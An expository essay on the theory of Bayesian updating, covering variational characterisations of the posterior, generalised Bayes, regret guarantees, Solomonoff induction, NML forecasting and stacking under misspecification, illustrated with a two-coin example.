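Physicists know this result as the Gibbs variational principle. At a fixed temperature, a system's equilibrium distribution over its states minimises the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy. Each state then has a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). To recover Bayes' rule, we set the temperature to one and give each hypothesis the energy L_n(h) − ln π(h). After one head, coin A has an energy of 0.916 and coin B of 2.303. The difference of 1.386 gives odds of four to one in favour of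 coin A. Strzalecki's *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) derives Bayes' rule from a lemma of this form. Knoblauch and colleagues trace the Bayesian version to 1975 work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan, and credit Arnold Zellner with rediscovering it in statistics.

Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, treated inference as a process whose inputs are the prior and the likelihoods, and whose outputs are the new weights, q, and the overall probability of the data, Z_n. He measured the information in each as an average log probability, weighted by q, and chose q to bring the output information as close as possible to the input information. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 after one head, the prior contributes −0.693 and the likelihoods −0.500, while the new weights contribute −0.500 and the data −0.693. Both sides total −1.193. Zellner called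 Bayes' rule 100% efficient because the input and output information are equal.

Zellner uses "information" in an unusual sense. He began by describing inefficient rules, whose output is less than their input, and unsatisfactory rules, which add extraneous information. But output minus input is F(q) + ln Z_n, or KL(q, w_n), which is never negative, so by his measures no rule can lose information. If the woman ignored the toss and kept her prior, her output would exceed her input by 0.223 nats, and she would count as having added information.

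In a comment published with the article, Solomon Kullback, for whom the KL divergence is partly named, proposed reversing the signs. Ignoring the toss then loses 0.223 nats, which sounds right, but becoming certain of coin A also loses 0.223 nats, even if the coin is A. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, find this paradoxical, since we usually call beliefs more informative when they are more concentrated on the truth. They conclude that the measure reflects agreement with the prior and the likelihoods, not closeness to the truth.

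### The average of the losses and the loss of the average

F contains the log losses of the individual hypotheses but not the log loss of their combined forecast. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted average of the two losses on the first head is 0.500. The combined forecast gives heads a probability of 0.68, which has a loss of 0.386.

The loss of the averaged forecast is never higher than the average of the losses. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values. The negative logarithm is convex, so −ln Σ_h q(h) p_h(x) ≤ Σ_h q(h) · (−ln p_h(x)). The two sides are equal only if every hypothesis with positive weight gave the observation the same probability.

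Suppose we replace the average of the losses in F with the loss of the averaged forecast, and keep the KL term. The last column of the table shows the new total.

| Weight on A | Average of the losses | Loss of the averaged forecast | Gap | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
| 0.72 | 0.611 | 0.459 | 0.152 | 0.559 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.115 | 0.578 |
| 1.00 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.916 |

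The minimum moves from 0.8 to about 0.72 because the new total equals F minus the gap, and the gap shrinks as more weight moves to A. F counts B's loss of 1.609 in full, in proportion to B's weight. Putting some weight on B adds less loss to the new total, because A's good forecast partly makes up for B's bad one.

By the woman's own prior, the new objective gives a worse forecast than Bayesian updating. Its weights of 0.72 and 0.28 give a forecast of 0.632 for the second toss, which has an expected log loss 0.005 nats higher than the Bayesian forecast of 0.68. The new objective uses the loss of the combined forecast, but on a toss that she has already seen. Its result also depends on how she groups her data. If she sees two heads, processing them one at a time gives A a weight of 0.857, but processing them together gives it 0.845. Minimising F gives 0.941 either way.

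So minimising F is not the same as minimising the loss of the combined forecast, although when the woman's prior is right about the coin it leads to good forecasts. (The difference is more serious when no hypothesis is true, since an average of wrong forecasts can then beat every one of them even in the long run.)

### Other losses and the learning rate

The proof does not require L_n(h) to be a log loss. For any other loss ℓ(h, x), the same steps show that weights proportional to π(h) · exp(−η · ℓ(h, x)) minimise η times the average loss plus KL(q, π). Here η > 0 is the learning rate, and the method is called generalised Bayes.

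Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, developed their framework for people who want to learn about one feature of a population without modelling everything else. Someone interested only in median income could give each candidate value θ a loss of |θ − x| for each observed income x. She needs a prior over the median, but no model of how incomes are distributed. They require that updating on two observations in turn give the same result as updating on both together. They prove that if the updated distribution minimises the average loss on the data plus a penalty for departing from the prior, this requirement makes the penalty a KL divergence.

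It does not determine the learning rate. If the incomes are in pence instead of pounds, every loss is a hundred times larger, and the same η gives a far more concentrated posterior. The Brier score has a similar ambiguity. After one head, its single-event form gives coin A a loss of 0.04 and coin B a loss of 0.64. With η = 1, the weight on A becomes 0.65. The form that adds up the squared errors for both outcomes doubles the losses, and the weight becomes 0.77. A learning rate of 2.31 on the single-event form would give A the Bayesian weight of 0.8.

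A learner can also multiply log loss by a learning rate η. With η = 2, one head raises the weight on A to 0.941, as two heads would under Bayes' rule. With η = 0.5, one head raises it only to 0.667. With η = 0, the data have no effect, and as η grows, the weight on the maximum-likelihood hypothesis approaches 1. Ordinary Bayesian updating has η = 1 because it treats the hypotheses' forecasts as literal probabilities of what the learner will observe.

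Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose η for other losses. One can equate the expected loss from a single observation with that from the prior, match the posterior's intervals to conventional confidence intervals, or judge how many observations the prior is equivalent to. For estimating a mean with squared error and a normal prior, matching the expected losses gives η = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the observations. Ordinary Bayesian updating would use the same value if the observations were normally distributed.

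Maximising the normalising sum Σ_h π(h) · exp(−η · ℓ(h, x)) is not a useful way to learn η from the data. Since the Brier losses are positive, the sum is largest at η = 0, where the learner ignores the data. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif prove a similar result for possibility functions, which represent uncertainty by degrees of possibility whose maximum is one, instead of by probabilities that sum to one. They conclude that the modeller has to supply the strength of evidence.

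### Belief posteriors and decision posteriors

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, ask whether the weights from such an update are still probabilities that someone could believe. They distinguish two things statisticians call a posterior. A belief posterior is what a person should believe about the hypotheses, given a joint probability model of hypotheses and data. A decision posterior is a rule for choosing among the hypotheses at random, which someone adopts because it scores well on an objective such as F. In a decision posterior, π is a default rule and need not express anyone's beliefs.

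They prove that a generalised posterior is also a belief posterior if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. The Brier score shows how restrictive this condition is. With coins A and B and η = 1, the woman updates exactly as a Bayesian would if the coins landed heads with probabilities 0.646 and 0.354 respectively. Her weights are therefore a belief posterior, but for different coins from the ones she has. If she adds a fair coin to her hypotheses, its Brier loss is 0.25 whether it lands heads or tails. To match her update, it would have to land heads with probability 0.523 and tails with probability 0.523. These probabilities sum to more than 1, so no such coin exists and her weights are no longer anyone's conditional beliefs.

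With log loss, the minimum of F is the cumulative loss of the Bayesian forecast. With other losses, adding the same constant to every hypothesis's loss changes the minimum but not the posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore reject comparing models by this minimum outside the log-loss case, and recommend scoring the models' forecasts directly.

They also point out that a person who judged weightings by expected loss alone would spread her weight only if there was a tie. After one head, she would put all her weight on coin A. Justifying a decision posterior that spreads its weight therefore requires some reason to value closeness to the default rule. They show that KL is the right penalty, within a broad family of divergences, if one wants independent problems to have independent solutions. They do not think this argument for KL applies when the parts of a problem interact, as in a time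 series or a network.

Ordinary Bayesian updating is well supported because it has both justifications. But its justification as a belief comes from the probability model, and someone who accepts that justification does not need F.

### Biased updating also minimises something

Strzalecki uses the same kind of objective to describe people who do not follow Bayes' rule. He multiplies the average log loss by a number λ, which plays the part of the learning rate, and adds μ times the entropy of q, where entropy measures how uncertain the weights are. If μ is less than one, the best weights are proportional to

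π(h)^α · p_h(x)^β, where α = 1/(1 − μ) and β = λ/(1 − μ).

Psychologists and economists use this formula to classify the errors people make in experiments on updating. To see its effects, suppose the woman drew her coin from a bag with one coin of type A for every four of type B, so A has a prior weight of 0.2. She tosses it once and it lands heads.

| Kind of updating | λ | μ | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
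| Bayes' rule | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Underweights the evidence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Overweights the evidence | 2 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Underweights the prior only | 2 | −1 | 0.667 |

In the last row, α is 0.5 and β is 1. The negative μ represents a preference for uncertain beliefs and halves both exponents. Doubling λ then restores the evidence to its normal weight. If μ is one or more, the person dislikes uncertainty so much that she puts all her weight on the hypothesis with the highest π(h) · p_h(x)^λ.

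Each of these people minimises her own objective exactly, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a λ below one is a mistake. Strzalecki observes that an economist may treat it as an error, while a statistician may recommend it as protection when all the hypotheses are somewhat wrong.

### The objection that any rule minimises something

Almost any updating rule is easy to represent as a minimiser. If a rule produces the weights r, then KL(q, r) is smallest when q equals r. Even the rule that divides each weight by the likelihood minimises KL(q, π) minus the average log loss. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) use this objective in *Coherent Information Deletion* to find the weights a learner should return to when she has to remove data she has already processed. Dividing the weights 0.8 and 0.2 by the likelihoods of a head takes the woman back to one half each.

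Statisticians raised versions of this objection when Zellner's article appeared. Kullback pointed out that the criterion is the divergence from the posterior, so the result follows immediately. José Bernardo wrote that the argument could be only as strong as the case for the criterion, and he was not convinced by Zellner's measure of the information in a likelihood. Zellner said in his reply that giving the prior and the data different weights would lead to a different rule. He later showed that with no prior among the inputs, the best weights are proportional to the likelihoods, and wrote in his *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) that there were now several optimal learning models.

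The posterior minimises other objectives besides F. In *Bayesian Posteriors Without Bayes' Theorem*, Hill and Dall'Aglio (2012) rescale the likelihoods to sum to one, divide each hypothesis's new weight by the product of its prior weight and rescaled likelihood, and take the logarithm of the largest ratio. They prove that the posterior minimises this number. For the original coins, with equal priors, it is 1 bit at the posterior, 1.32 bits at certainty in A and 2.32 bits at the prior, whereas F has the same value at certainty in A as at the prior. Someone who knew only that the woman's weights always followed Bayes' rule could not tell which objective she had in mind, if any.

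In his comment on Zellner, the physicist E. T. Jaynes wrote that he expected others to find such results, and he counted the fact that many approaches lead to the same rule as a strength of Bayesian methods. This is a fair point in the rule's favour, but it makes any one of these objectives harder to identify as the rule's purpose.

A better defence of F is that it can be written down from the prior and the losses alone, and minimising it then yields the posterior, whereas writing down KL(q, r) requires already knowing the rule's answer. F's form is also less arbitrary than the objection suggests, since Bissiri and colleagues argue for it from the requirement that updating in steps give the same result as updating all at once.

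F is also useful in practice because one can calculate it without Z_n. In large models, finding Z_n may require a sum or integral that is too long to compute. Statisticians instead minimise F over a restricted set of manageable distributions, a method called variational inference. Suppose the woman has equal priors, has seen two heads, and can record her weights only in tenths. F is 1.194 at a weight of 0.8 on A, 1.092 at 0.9 and 1.139 at 1, so she should record 0.9. The exact posterior weight is 0.941. Each value of F is also an upper limit on the cumulative log loss of the Bayesian forecast, here 1.079, so she can use the lowest value, 1.092, as an estimate of that loss.

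Knoblauch and colleagues prove that variational inference gives the best approximation in the restricted set, as measured by F. They add that other approximations often work better in practice, either because minimising F is not what the user wants or because the set contains nothing close to the posterior. For example, if the posterior is centred on 0 and the only options are centred on −100 and 100, even the better option is useless. They conclude more generally that a posterior suits a problem only if minimising F reflects the goals of the inference. Someone who wants an accurate combined forecast therefore needs a further argument for using the posterior, because F scores the hypotheses separately.

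## How close the Bayesian forecast stays to the best hypothesis

The Bayesian forecast's own loss comes with a guarantee. It concerns regret, which is a forecaster's cumulative log loss minus that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. The guarantee holds on every sequence of observations, whether or not any hypothesis is true, and the proof takes two lines. We start from the formula for L_n and drop every term of the sum except the one for h:

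L_n = −ln Σ_g π(g) · exp(−L_n(g))

≤ −ln [π(h) · exp(−L_n(h))] = L_n(h) + ln(1/π(h)).

No term is negative, so dropping some can only make the sum smaller and its negative logarithm larger. h can be any hypothesis, including the one that turns out best. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the total regret is at most ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, however long the sequence. Over a million observations, that is about seven millionths of a nat per forecast.

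We can see why the regret stops growing by rearranging the formula for the posterior weight:

L_n − L_n(h) = ln (w_n(h)/π(h)).

The Bayesian forecast's total log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis h only by the logarithm of the factor by which h's weight has grown. After two heads, the weight of coin A has risen from 0.5 to 0.941, a factor of 1.88. The natural logarithm of 1.88 is 0.633, which equals the difference between the Bayesian loss of 1.079 and A's loss of 0.446. Because a weight cannot exceed one, this difference cannot grow without limit.

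This regret also cannot be negative, because an average of likelihoods is never higher than the largest of them. The guarantee for each hypothesis depends on its prior weight. If the woman gives A a prior weight of 0.9, she can finish at most 0.105 nats behind A but as much as 2.303 nats behind B.

The guarantee limits how much more the Bayesian forecast loses than the best hypothesis, not how much it loses in total. In the earlier example of ten tails, where coins A and C both favoured heads, the Bayesian forecast lost 16.8 nats, but coin A lost 16.1, so the regret was within the limit of 0.693. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, explain why a guarantee that assumes nothing about the data must restrict which rival forecasters it covers. For any sequence, some forecaster predicts it perfectly, and no single forecaster can stay close to all of these. The alternative is to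 assume something about the source of the data and allow any rival.

This argument depends on the logarithm, unlike the argument from expected accuracy, because it uses the identity relating L_n to the average likelihood. Merhav and Feder describe similar bounds for other losses. Vovk and, independently, Littlestone and Warmuth obtained these bounds with exponential weights. For N hypotheses, the regret is at most ln N times a constant that depends on the loss.

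### Solomonoff's mixture of programs

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a forecaster that treats every computable prediction method as a hypothesis. A method's prior weight halves with each extra bit in the program that describes it. For a program of 1,000 bits, ln(1/π(h)) is 1,000 × ln 2, so the forecaster's cumulative loss exceeds that program's by at most 693 nats on any sequence.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, separates two claims about such a mixture. The first is that it learns the true probabilities, which requires that a computable process generate the data. The second is that it predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, which the regret bound establishes without any assumption about how the data are generated.

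Demski acknowledged that this bound does not need his "grain of truth" condition. Even if no computable hypothesis is true, and the weights never settle on one, the mixture has almost as low a log loss as any computable learning method. He added that the mixture might then be miscalibrated, but this could not add much to its log loss.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) considers a coin whose probability of heads is a number no program can compute, so no hypothesis in the mixture uses that probability. But a short program can compute Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). On such a coin, the rule's average extra loss per toss tends to zero, so the mixture's does too.

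Nobody can run the mixture, however. Sterkenburg gives a simplified version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing an outcome to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 0.5. The predictor then loses at least 0.693 nats on every observation. The sequence is computable, so another program predicts it with no loss, and the first predictor's regret grows without limit. A predictor with bounded regret against every computable predictor therefore cannot be computable. Demski gave the need for infinite computing power as a reason to look elsewhere for advice to agents with limited resources.

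The guarantee does not automatically carry over to approximations. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can be arbitrarily close to the mixture in KL divergence and still have a total squared error that grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. Suppose the mixture gives some opening sequence a probability of one in a million. An approximation could forecast badly after that opening and hardly increase the divergence, because the divergence is an average weighted by the mixture's probabilities. But if the environment always begins with that opening, the approximation would forecast badly every time.

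A second difficulty is that the constant can be large. A specialised rival may contain a lot of background knowledge, which makes its program long and the bound against it weak. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the mixture access to the same background information. They prove that a rival's advantage is then at most the information its program holds about the data beyond that background, plus a constant. Even an infinitely long program may have little advantage if it is full of random digits unrelated to the data. This makes the guarantee more useful, though it still applies to an ideal predictor.

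### A forecaster with a smaller worst case

Even when a forecaster's regret is small, another forecaster's may be smaller. Suppose the woman will toss her coin exactly twice and wants to minimise her worst-case regret, the largest regret she could have on any sequence. The best forecaster by this measure is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) forecaster, which Yuri Shtarkov introduced in 1987. For each whole sequence, it takes the highest probability that any hypothesis gives that sequence, then divides these probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.

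For coins A and B the highest probabilities are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64, which sum to 1.6.

| Tosses | Coin A | Coin B | Highest | NML | Bayes, equal priors | Regret of NML | Regret of Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H H | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.470 | 0.633 |
| H T | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.470 | 0 |
| T H | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.470 | 0 |
| T T | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.470 | 0.633 |

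On every sequence, the NML forecaster's probability is the best hypothesis's probability divided by 1.6, so its regret is always ln 1.6 = 0.470. Any other forecaster must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, because both sets of probabilities sum to one, and its regret on that sequence is higher. NML is therefore the only forecaster with the smallest worst-case regret.

No prior over A and B can match it. Heads–tails has probability 0.16 under both coins, so it has probability 0.16 under every weighted average of them, and the same is true of tails–heads. Heads–heads and tails–tails share the remaining 0.68, so at least one of them has probability 0.34 or less. The regret on that sequence is at least ln(0.64/0.34) = 0.633. Equal priors give a worst-case regret of 0.633, and any other prior gives a higher one.

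The NML forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and then gives a repeat a probability of 0.8. This is the plan that looked overconfident under the woman's own prior. Its loss is larger when the tosses differ, where both coins have also done badly, in exchange for a smaller loss when the tosses agree and one coin has done well. A Bayesian could make the same forecasts, but only by starting with different hypotheses, such as two equally likely coins that land heads with probabilities 0.887 and 0.113.

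NML also requires her to know in advance how many times she will toss the coin. If the first toss lands heads, it forecasts a second head at 0.8 if she plans two tosses and 0.714 if she plans three. The Bayesian forecast is 0.68 in both cases. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) expresses NML's dependence on the length of the sequence through a prior that changes with that length and may include negative weights.

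The advantage of NML shrinks as the data accumulate. For ten tosses, its regret is 0.673, compared with a worst case of 0.693 for equal priors. Merhav and Feder explain why in their survey. With N equally likely hypotheses, the sum that NML divides by equals N times the probability of correctly guessing which one generated the data. After two tosses, the woman would guess her coin correctly 80% of the time, so the sum is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. After ten, she would be right 98% of the time. When the data make the hypotheses easy to tell apart, no forecaster can guarantee a regret much below ln N, and a Bayesian with equal priors already guarantees a regret of at most ln N.

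### When there are infinitely many hypotheses

If the woman spreads her prior evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1, no single bias has a positive prior weight, so the simple bound is infinite. Her regret is still finite, because neighbouring biases make almost the same forecasts. Her even prior leads to Laplace's rule, whose worst-case regret over T tosses is ln(T + 1) (Koolen, 2026, *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 13*). For 1,000 tosses this is 6.91 nats, compared with about 3.7 for the NML forecaster. A prior proposed by Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on extreme biases, has a worst case of at most 4.15. It changes Laplace's rule only slightly, to (heads so far + ½)/(tosses so far + 1), and does not require her to know when she will stop.

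The choice of prior can also improve the typical case. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) constructs a mixture of betting strategies and measures regret in the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. With a prior concentrated near a bet of zero, regret grows no faster than ln n in the worst case. When the data are random, it grows only as fast as ln ln n with probability one.

For some infinite sets of hypotheses, no prior keeps the forecast close to the best hypothesis. Suppose each hypothesis is a threshold between 0 and 1 and predicts "yes" for any number above it. An opponent can keep choosing a number in the middle of the range of thresholds that still fit, then give whichever answer the learner thought less likely. The learner loses at least 0.693 nats each time, even though some threshold fits every answer.

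*Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) avoids such cases by requiring the opponent to draw the questions from distributions that are not too concentrated. It also assumes that one of the hypotheses generates the answers. One of its two algorithms is a Bayesian forecast that puts equal priors on a finite selection of hypotheses and renews the selection from time to time. When the set of hypotheses is not too rich, this algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The other algorithm uses maximum likelihood and is for opponents whose questions depend only on earlier questions.

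### Worst-case expected regret

The conclusion changes if we average over the data that each hypothesis would generate. If coin A is the true one, a forecaster's expected regret against A is the KL divergence from A's probabilities for the sequences to the forecaster's. The worst-case expected regret is the larger of this figure and the corresponding one for B.

For two tosses, the Bayesian forecast with equal priors has an expected regret of 0.64 × 0.633 + 0.32 × 0 + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.34) = 0.319 if the coin is A and, by symmetry, the same if it is B. The NML forecaster's expected regret is 0.96 × 0.470 + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.40) = 0.359 with either coin, so the Bayesian forecast now does better.

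No other forecaster can keep its expected regrets against A and B both below 0.319. For any forecaster Q, the average of the two regrets is 0.319 plus the KL divergence from the equal-prior mixture to Q. That divergence is never negative, so the average is at least 0.319, and the larger regret is at least the average.

This is an instance of the redundancy–capacity theorem, which Merhav and Feder attribute to Gallager and, independently, to Davisson, Leon-Garcia and Ryabko. Each prior determines the mutual information between the hypothesis and the data, which here is 0.319. The prior that maximises it yields the mixture with the smallest worst-case expected regret. Merhav and Feder also report, more generally, that for any forecaster, some mixture of the hypotheses has an expected regret at least as low whichever hypothesis is true.

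The prior in this theorem need not describe anyone's beliefs. Suppose the woman drew her coin from the bag with one coin of type A for every four of type B. If she uses a prior of 0.2 for A, which matches the bag, her expected regret over two tosses is 0.785 if the coin is A and 0.077 if it is B. Weighted by her prior, this averages 0.219, which is lower than the 0.319 she would get from equal priors. No other prior would give her a lower average, but equal priors minimise her expected regret in the worse case.

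Adding a fair coin to A and B makes the difference plainer. For two tosses, the theorem's prior gives the fair coin no weight, because the mixture of A and B already predicts it well, with an expected regret of 0.069. For ten tosses, that regret would rise to 1.02 if the fair coin still had no weight, so the prior must give it some. Someone sure that the coin is fair would hardly accept either prior as her opinion.

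As the example shows, the best prior can depend on the number of observations, n. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) proves that, for any set of hypotheses, there is a single prior whose forecasts have a cumulative error within order ln n of the best possible at every n. Researchers still use Bayesian mixtures to find the lowest achievable regret in new settings. For example, *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) uses one to derive an upper bound on worst-case expected regret for forecasts that can depend on the whole past.

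### The rival and the sequence

The regret bound gives Demski's tempting claim a definite meaning. On every sequence, it keeps a global quantity, the Bayesian forecast's total loss over all rounds, close to the loss of the best single hypothesis. It does not guarantee the lowest possible loss, because a fixed average of several hypotheses can sometimes do better than any of them.

The comparison also takes the sequence as given. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* assumes that the predictor's decision does not influence the environment. The inequality holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast, but L_n(h) is then the loss of h on a sequence that the Bayesian forecast helped to produce. Suppose someone controls the woman's coin and makes it land heads whenever she forecasts heads at 0.75 or more, and otherwise alternate between heads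 and tails. Her Bayesian forecasts alternate between 0.5 and 0.68, and she loses 1.833 nats every two tosses, the same as coin A, so her regret is zero after each pair. If she had forecast 0.8 every time, as A does, the coin would always have landed heads and she would have lost only 0.446 nats every two tosses.

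## When a blend predicts better than every hypothesis

Staying close to the best hypothesis helps little if all the hypotheses are bad. Suppose the woman's coin is fair, but she is sure that it is either A or B. Her hypotheses are then a misspecified class, meaning that none of them is the true process. She tosses the coin 100 times and gets 55 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin, one standard deviation above the expected 50.

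Each head multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, and each tail divides them by four. With ten more heads than tails, the odds reach 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, even though A is false.

| Forecaster | Log loss over 100 tosses | Next forecast for heads | Expected log loss on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 84.7 | 0.8 | 0.916 |
| Coin B | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0.916 |
| Bayesian forecast | 85.4 | 0.8 | 0.916 |
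| Half A, half B, never updated | 69.3 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The last row shows a blend, a weighted average of forecasts whose weights are chosen to make the average accurate. Its forecast is the one the woman made before her first toss. If she had kept that forecast for all 100 tosses, her total log loss would have been 16.1 nats lower. The regret bound holds, since the Bayesian forecast's loss was only 0.693 nats higher than coin A's. But the bound does not cover blends, and this blend's loss was 15.4 nats lower than coin A's.

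### Why the weights keep swinging

When the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, but updating still tends to favour one of them strongly. The weights depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which tends to grow even as the proportion of heads approaches one half. This difference is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability on each toss, and its typical size after n tosses is √n. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads is one standard deviation. The proportion of heads is then 50.5%, and the odds in favour of A are 4¹⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits.

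Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use these same two coins to explain how a Bayesian can become confident without good reason. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is a 76% chance that the odds favour one hypothesis by at least 256 to one, and after 10,000 tosses the chance is 98%. But the walk also returns to its starting point, where each coin has a weight of one half, an average of about seven times in the first 100 tosses and 79 times in the first 10,000. The woman is therefore nearly certain of one hypothesis most of the time, but which hypothesis that is can change.

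Demski's example of non-convergence relied on the same kind of tie. The commenter asked whether convergence would still fail if the true probability were 0.500001. It would then succeed, because heads would outnumber tails by an average of two per million tosses, and the weight would eventually settle on coin A. But random swings would hide this drift for about the first 250 billion tosses. Convergence also wouldn't help her forecasts, since she would end up permanently giving heads a probability of 0.8.

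### Where the weight gathers

Suppose the observations come independently from one fixed process, and the KL divergence from that process to hypothesis g is d nats larger than the divergence to h. Then g incurs about d nats more log loss per observation than h, and after n observations the ratio of g's weight to h's has shrunk roughly as exp(−nd). R. H. Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior weight concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. With a fair coin, A and B tie for closest, and the weight swings between them.

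If the true probability of heads is 0.6, coin A is closer and its weight tends to one. Its expected log loss is 0.778 per toss. A blend of two thirds A and one third B forecasts heads at 0.6 and has an expected loss of 0.673. Even the half-and-half blend does better than A, at 0.693. The half-and-half blend beats the closer coin whenever the probability of heads is between 0.34 and 0.66, so in that range the woman's forecasts will in the long run be worse than if she had never updated.

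Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data usually reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally cannot fix a misspecified hypothesis class. He also warns that the closest hypothesis in KL divergence may be an odd choice. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few observations to which a hypothesis gave very low probability can outweigh its good forecasts on all the others. Removing one outlier can then change which hypothesis is closest.

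### Averaging is not combination

Thomas Minka expressed the distinction at work here by saying that Bayesian model averaging is not model combination. Bayesian averaging gives a sequence the probability

Σ_h π(h) · Π_i p_h(x_i),

while a blend with fixed weights q gives it

Π_i Σ_h q(h) · p_h(x_i).

The first formula describes someone who picks one coin at random and uses it for every toss. The second describes someone who picks a coin again before each toss. If she picks A or B with equal probability each time, her tosses are indistinguishable from those of a fair coin. For any sequence of 55 heads and 45 tails, the second formula gives a probability about ten million times as high as the first does.

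Bayesian averaging mixes forecasts only because the learner does not yet know which hypothesis is right, so the mixing stops once the data have settled the question. Combination means choosing the weights that make the mixed forecast itself most accurate. The objective F scores the hypotheses separately, so combination instead minimises the total loss of the averaged forecast over many observations. For the 100 tosses, the best weights are 0.583 on A and 0.417 on B. They give a forecast of 0.55 and a total loss of 68.8 nats. On the next toss of a fair coin, this forecast has an expected loss of 0.698 nats, only 0.005 more than the best possible.

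Stacking applies this idea to models that have parameters of their own to learn. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose weights w_k for the models k to maximise

(1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_k w_k · p_k(x_i | all the other observations).

Each model forecasts an observation after being fitted to all the other observations, so overfitting that observation can't improve its score. Coins A and B have no parameters to estimate, so leaving out a toss doesn't change their forecasts.

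In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converges on the candidate with mean 3, whose expected log loss is 0.08 nats higher than that of the true distribution. A blend of the candidates with means 3 and 4 can reduce that excess to about 0.01. In the simulations, stacking had a better log score than Bayesian averaging except in very small samples. Stacking cannot reproduce the true distribution exactly, because every blend of two or more candidates is wider. Yoo (2018) repeats in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that weighted averages cannot reproduce a true distribution that arises in some other way.

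The simulation also shows how Bayesian weights depend on the list of candidates. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the candidate with mean 4, each with the same prior weight as the others, Bayesian averaging gave that candidate more weight and the averaged forecasts became worse. Stacking was unaffected, since copies don't add new blends. A Bayesian could divide one prior weight among the copies, but she would first have to notice them.

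The next experiment used regression, with an outcome that depended weakly on 15 variables and 15 models that each used only one of them. Stacking the predictive distributions gave the best log scores in most cases, for samples of 5 to 200 observations. Bayesian averaging eventually became equivalent to choosing a single model. In a second test, one model contained all the variables, so the class was correctly specified. Bayesian averaging and choosing a single model by marginal likelihood still did worst in large samples, because vague priors on the coefficients had penalised the larger models. That failure would therefore not support an argument about misspecification.

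Stacking is weaker in small samples because its weights depend on an estimate of how well each blend will predict, and this estimate is noisy when there are few observations. Yao and colleagues found that their approximation of the leave-one-out forecasts was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. The survey *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports other work in which stacking was more robust than Bayesian averaging, and suggests that this may be because stacking uses held-out data.

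### Fitting the forecast directly

Stacking chooses weights for a short list of models. *Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024) extends it to hypotheses indexed by a continuous parameter θ. The method chooses a distribution q(θ) so that the forecast averaged over q has the best score on the data. With log loss, it takes the logarithm after averaging over the hypotheses, whereas the Bayesian objective takes it before. The method can also include a penalty for departing from the prior or the posterior. As the penalty for departing from the posterior grows, q approaches the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

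In the paper's simplest example, the hypotheses are normal distributions with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, but the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The Bayesian posterior for θ narrows to a point at 0, so the Bayesian forecast keeps a standard deviation of about 1, half the true value. In the long run, its log loss is 0.807 nats per observation higher than that of the true distribution. The predictive method spreads θ around 0 with a standard deviation of √3, so its forecast has variance 3 + 1 = 4 and exactly matches the true distribution.

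The distribution q now describes θ as though it varied from one observation to the next, rather than expressing uncertainty about a single true value. Sometimes θ does vary. Lai and colleagues simulated noisy microscope images of a protein whose opening differed from molecule to molecule. The Bayesian posterior concentrated on a single opening, while their method, using a different proper score, recovered the distribution of openings from 10,000 images. They also treat a wide q as a warning sign. In data on turnout at the 2000 US presidential election, a model that gave income the same effect in every state produced unusually wide distributions for Alaska and Kentucky. When they let the effect vary by state, those two states had different slopes.

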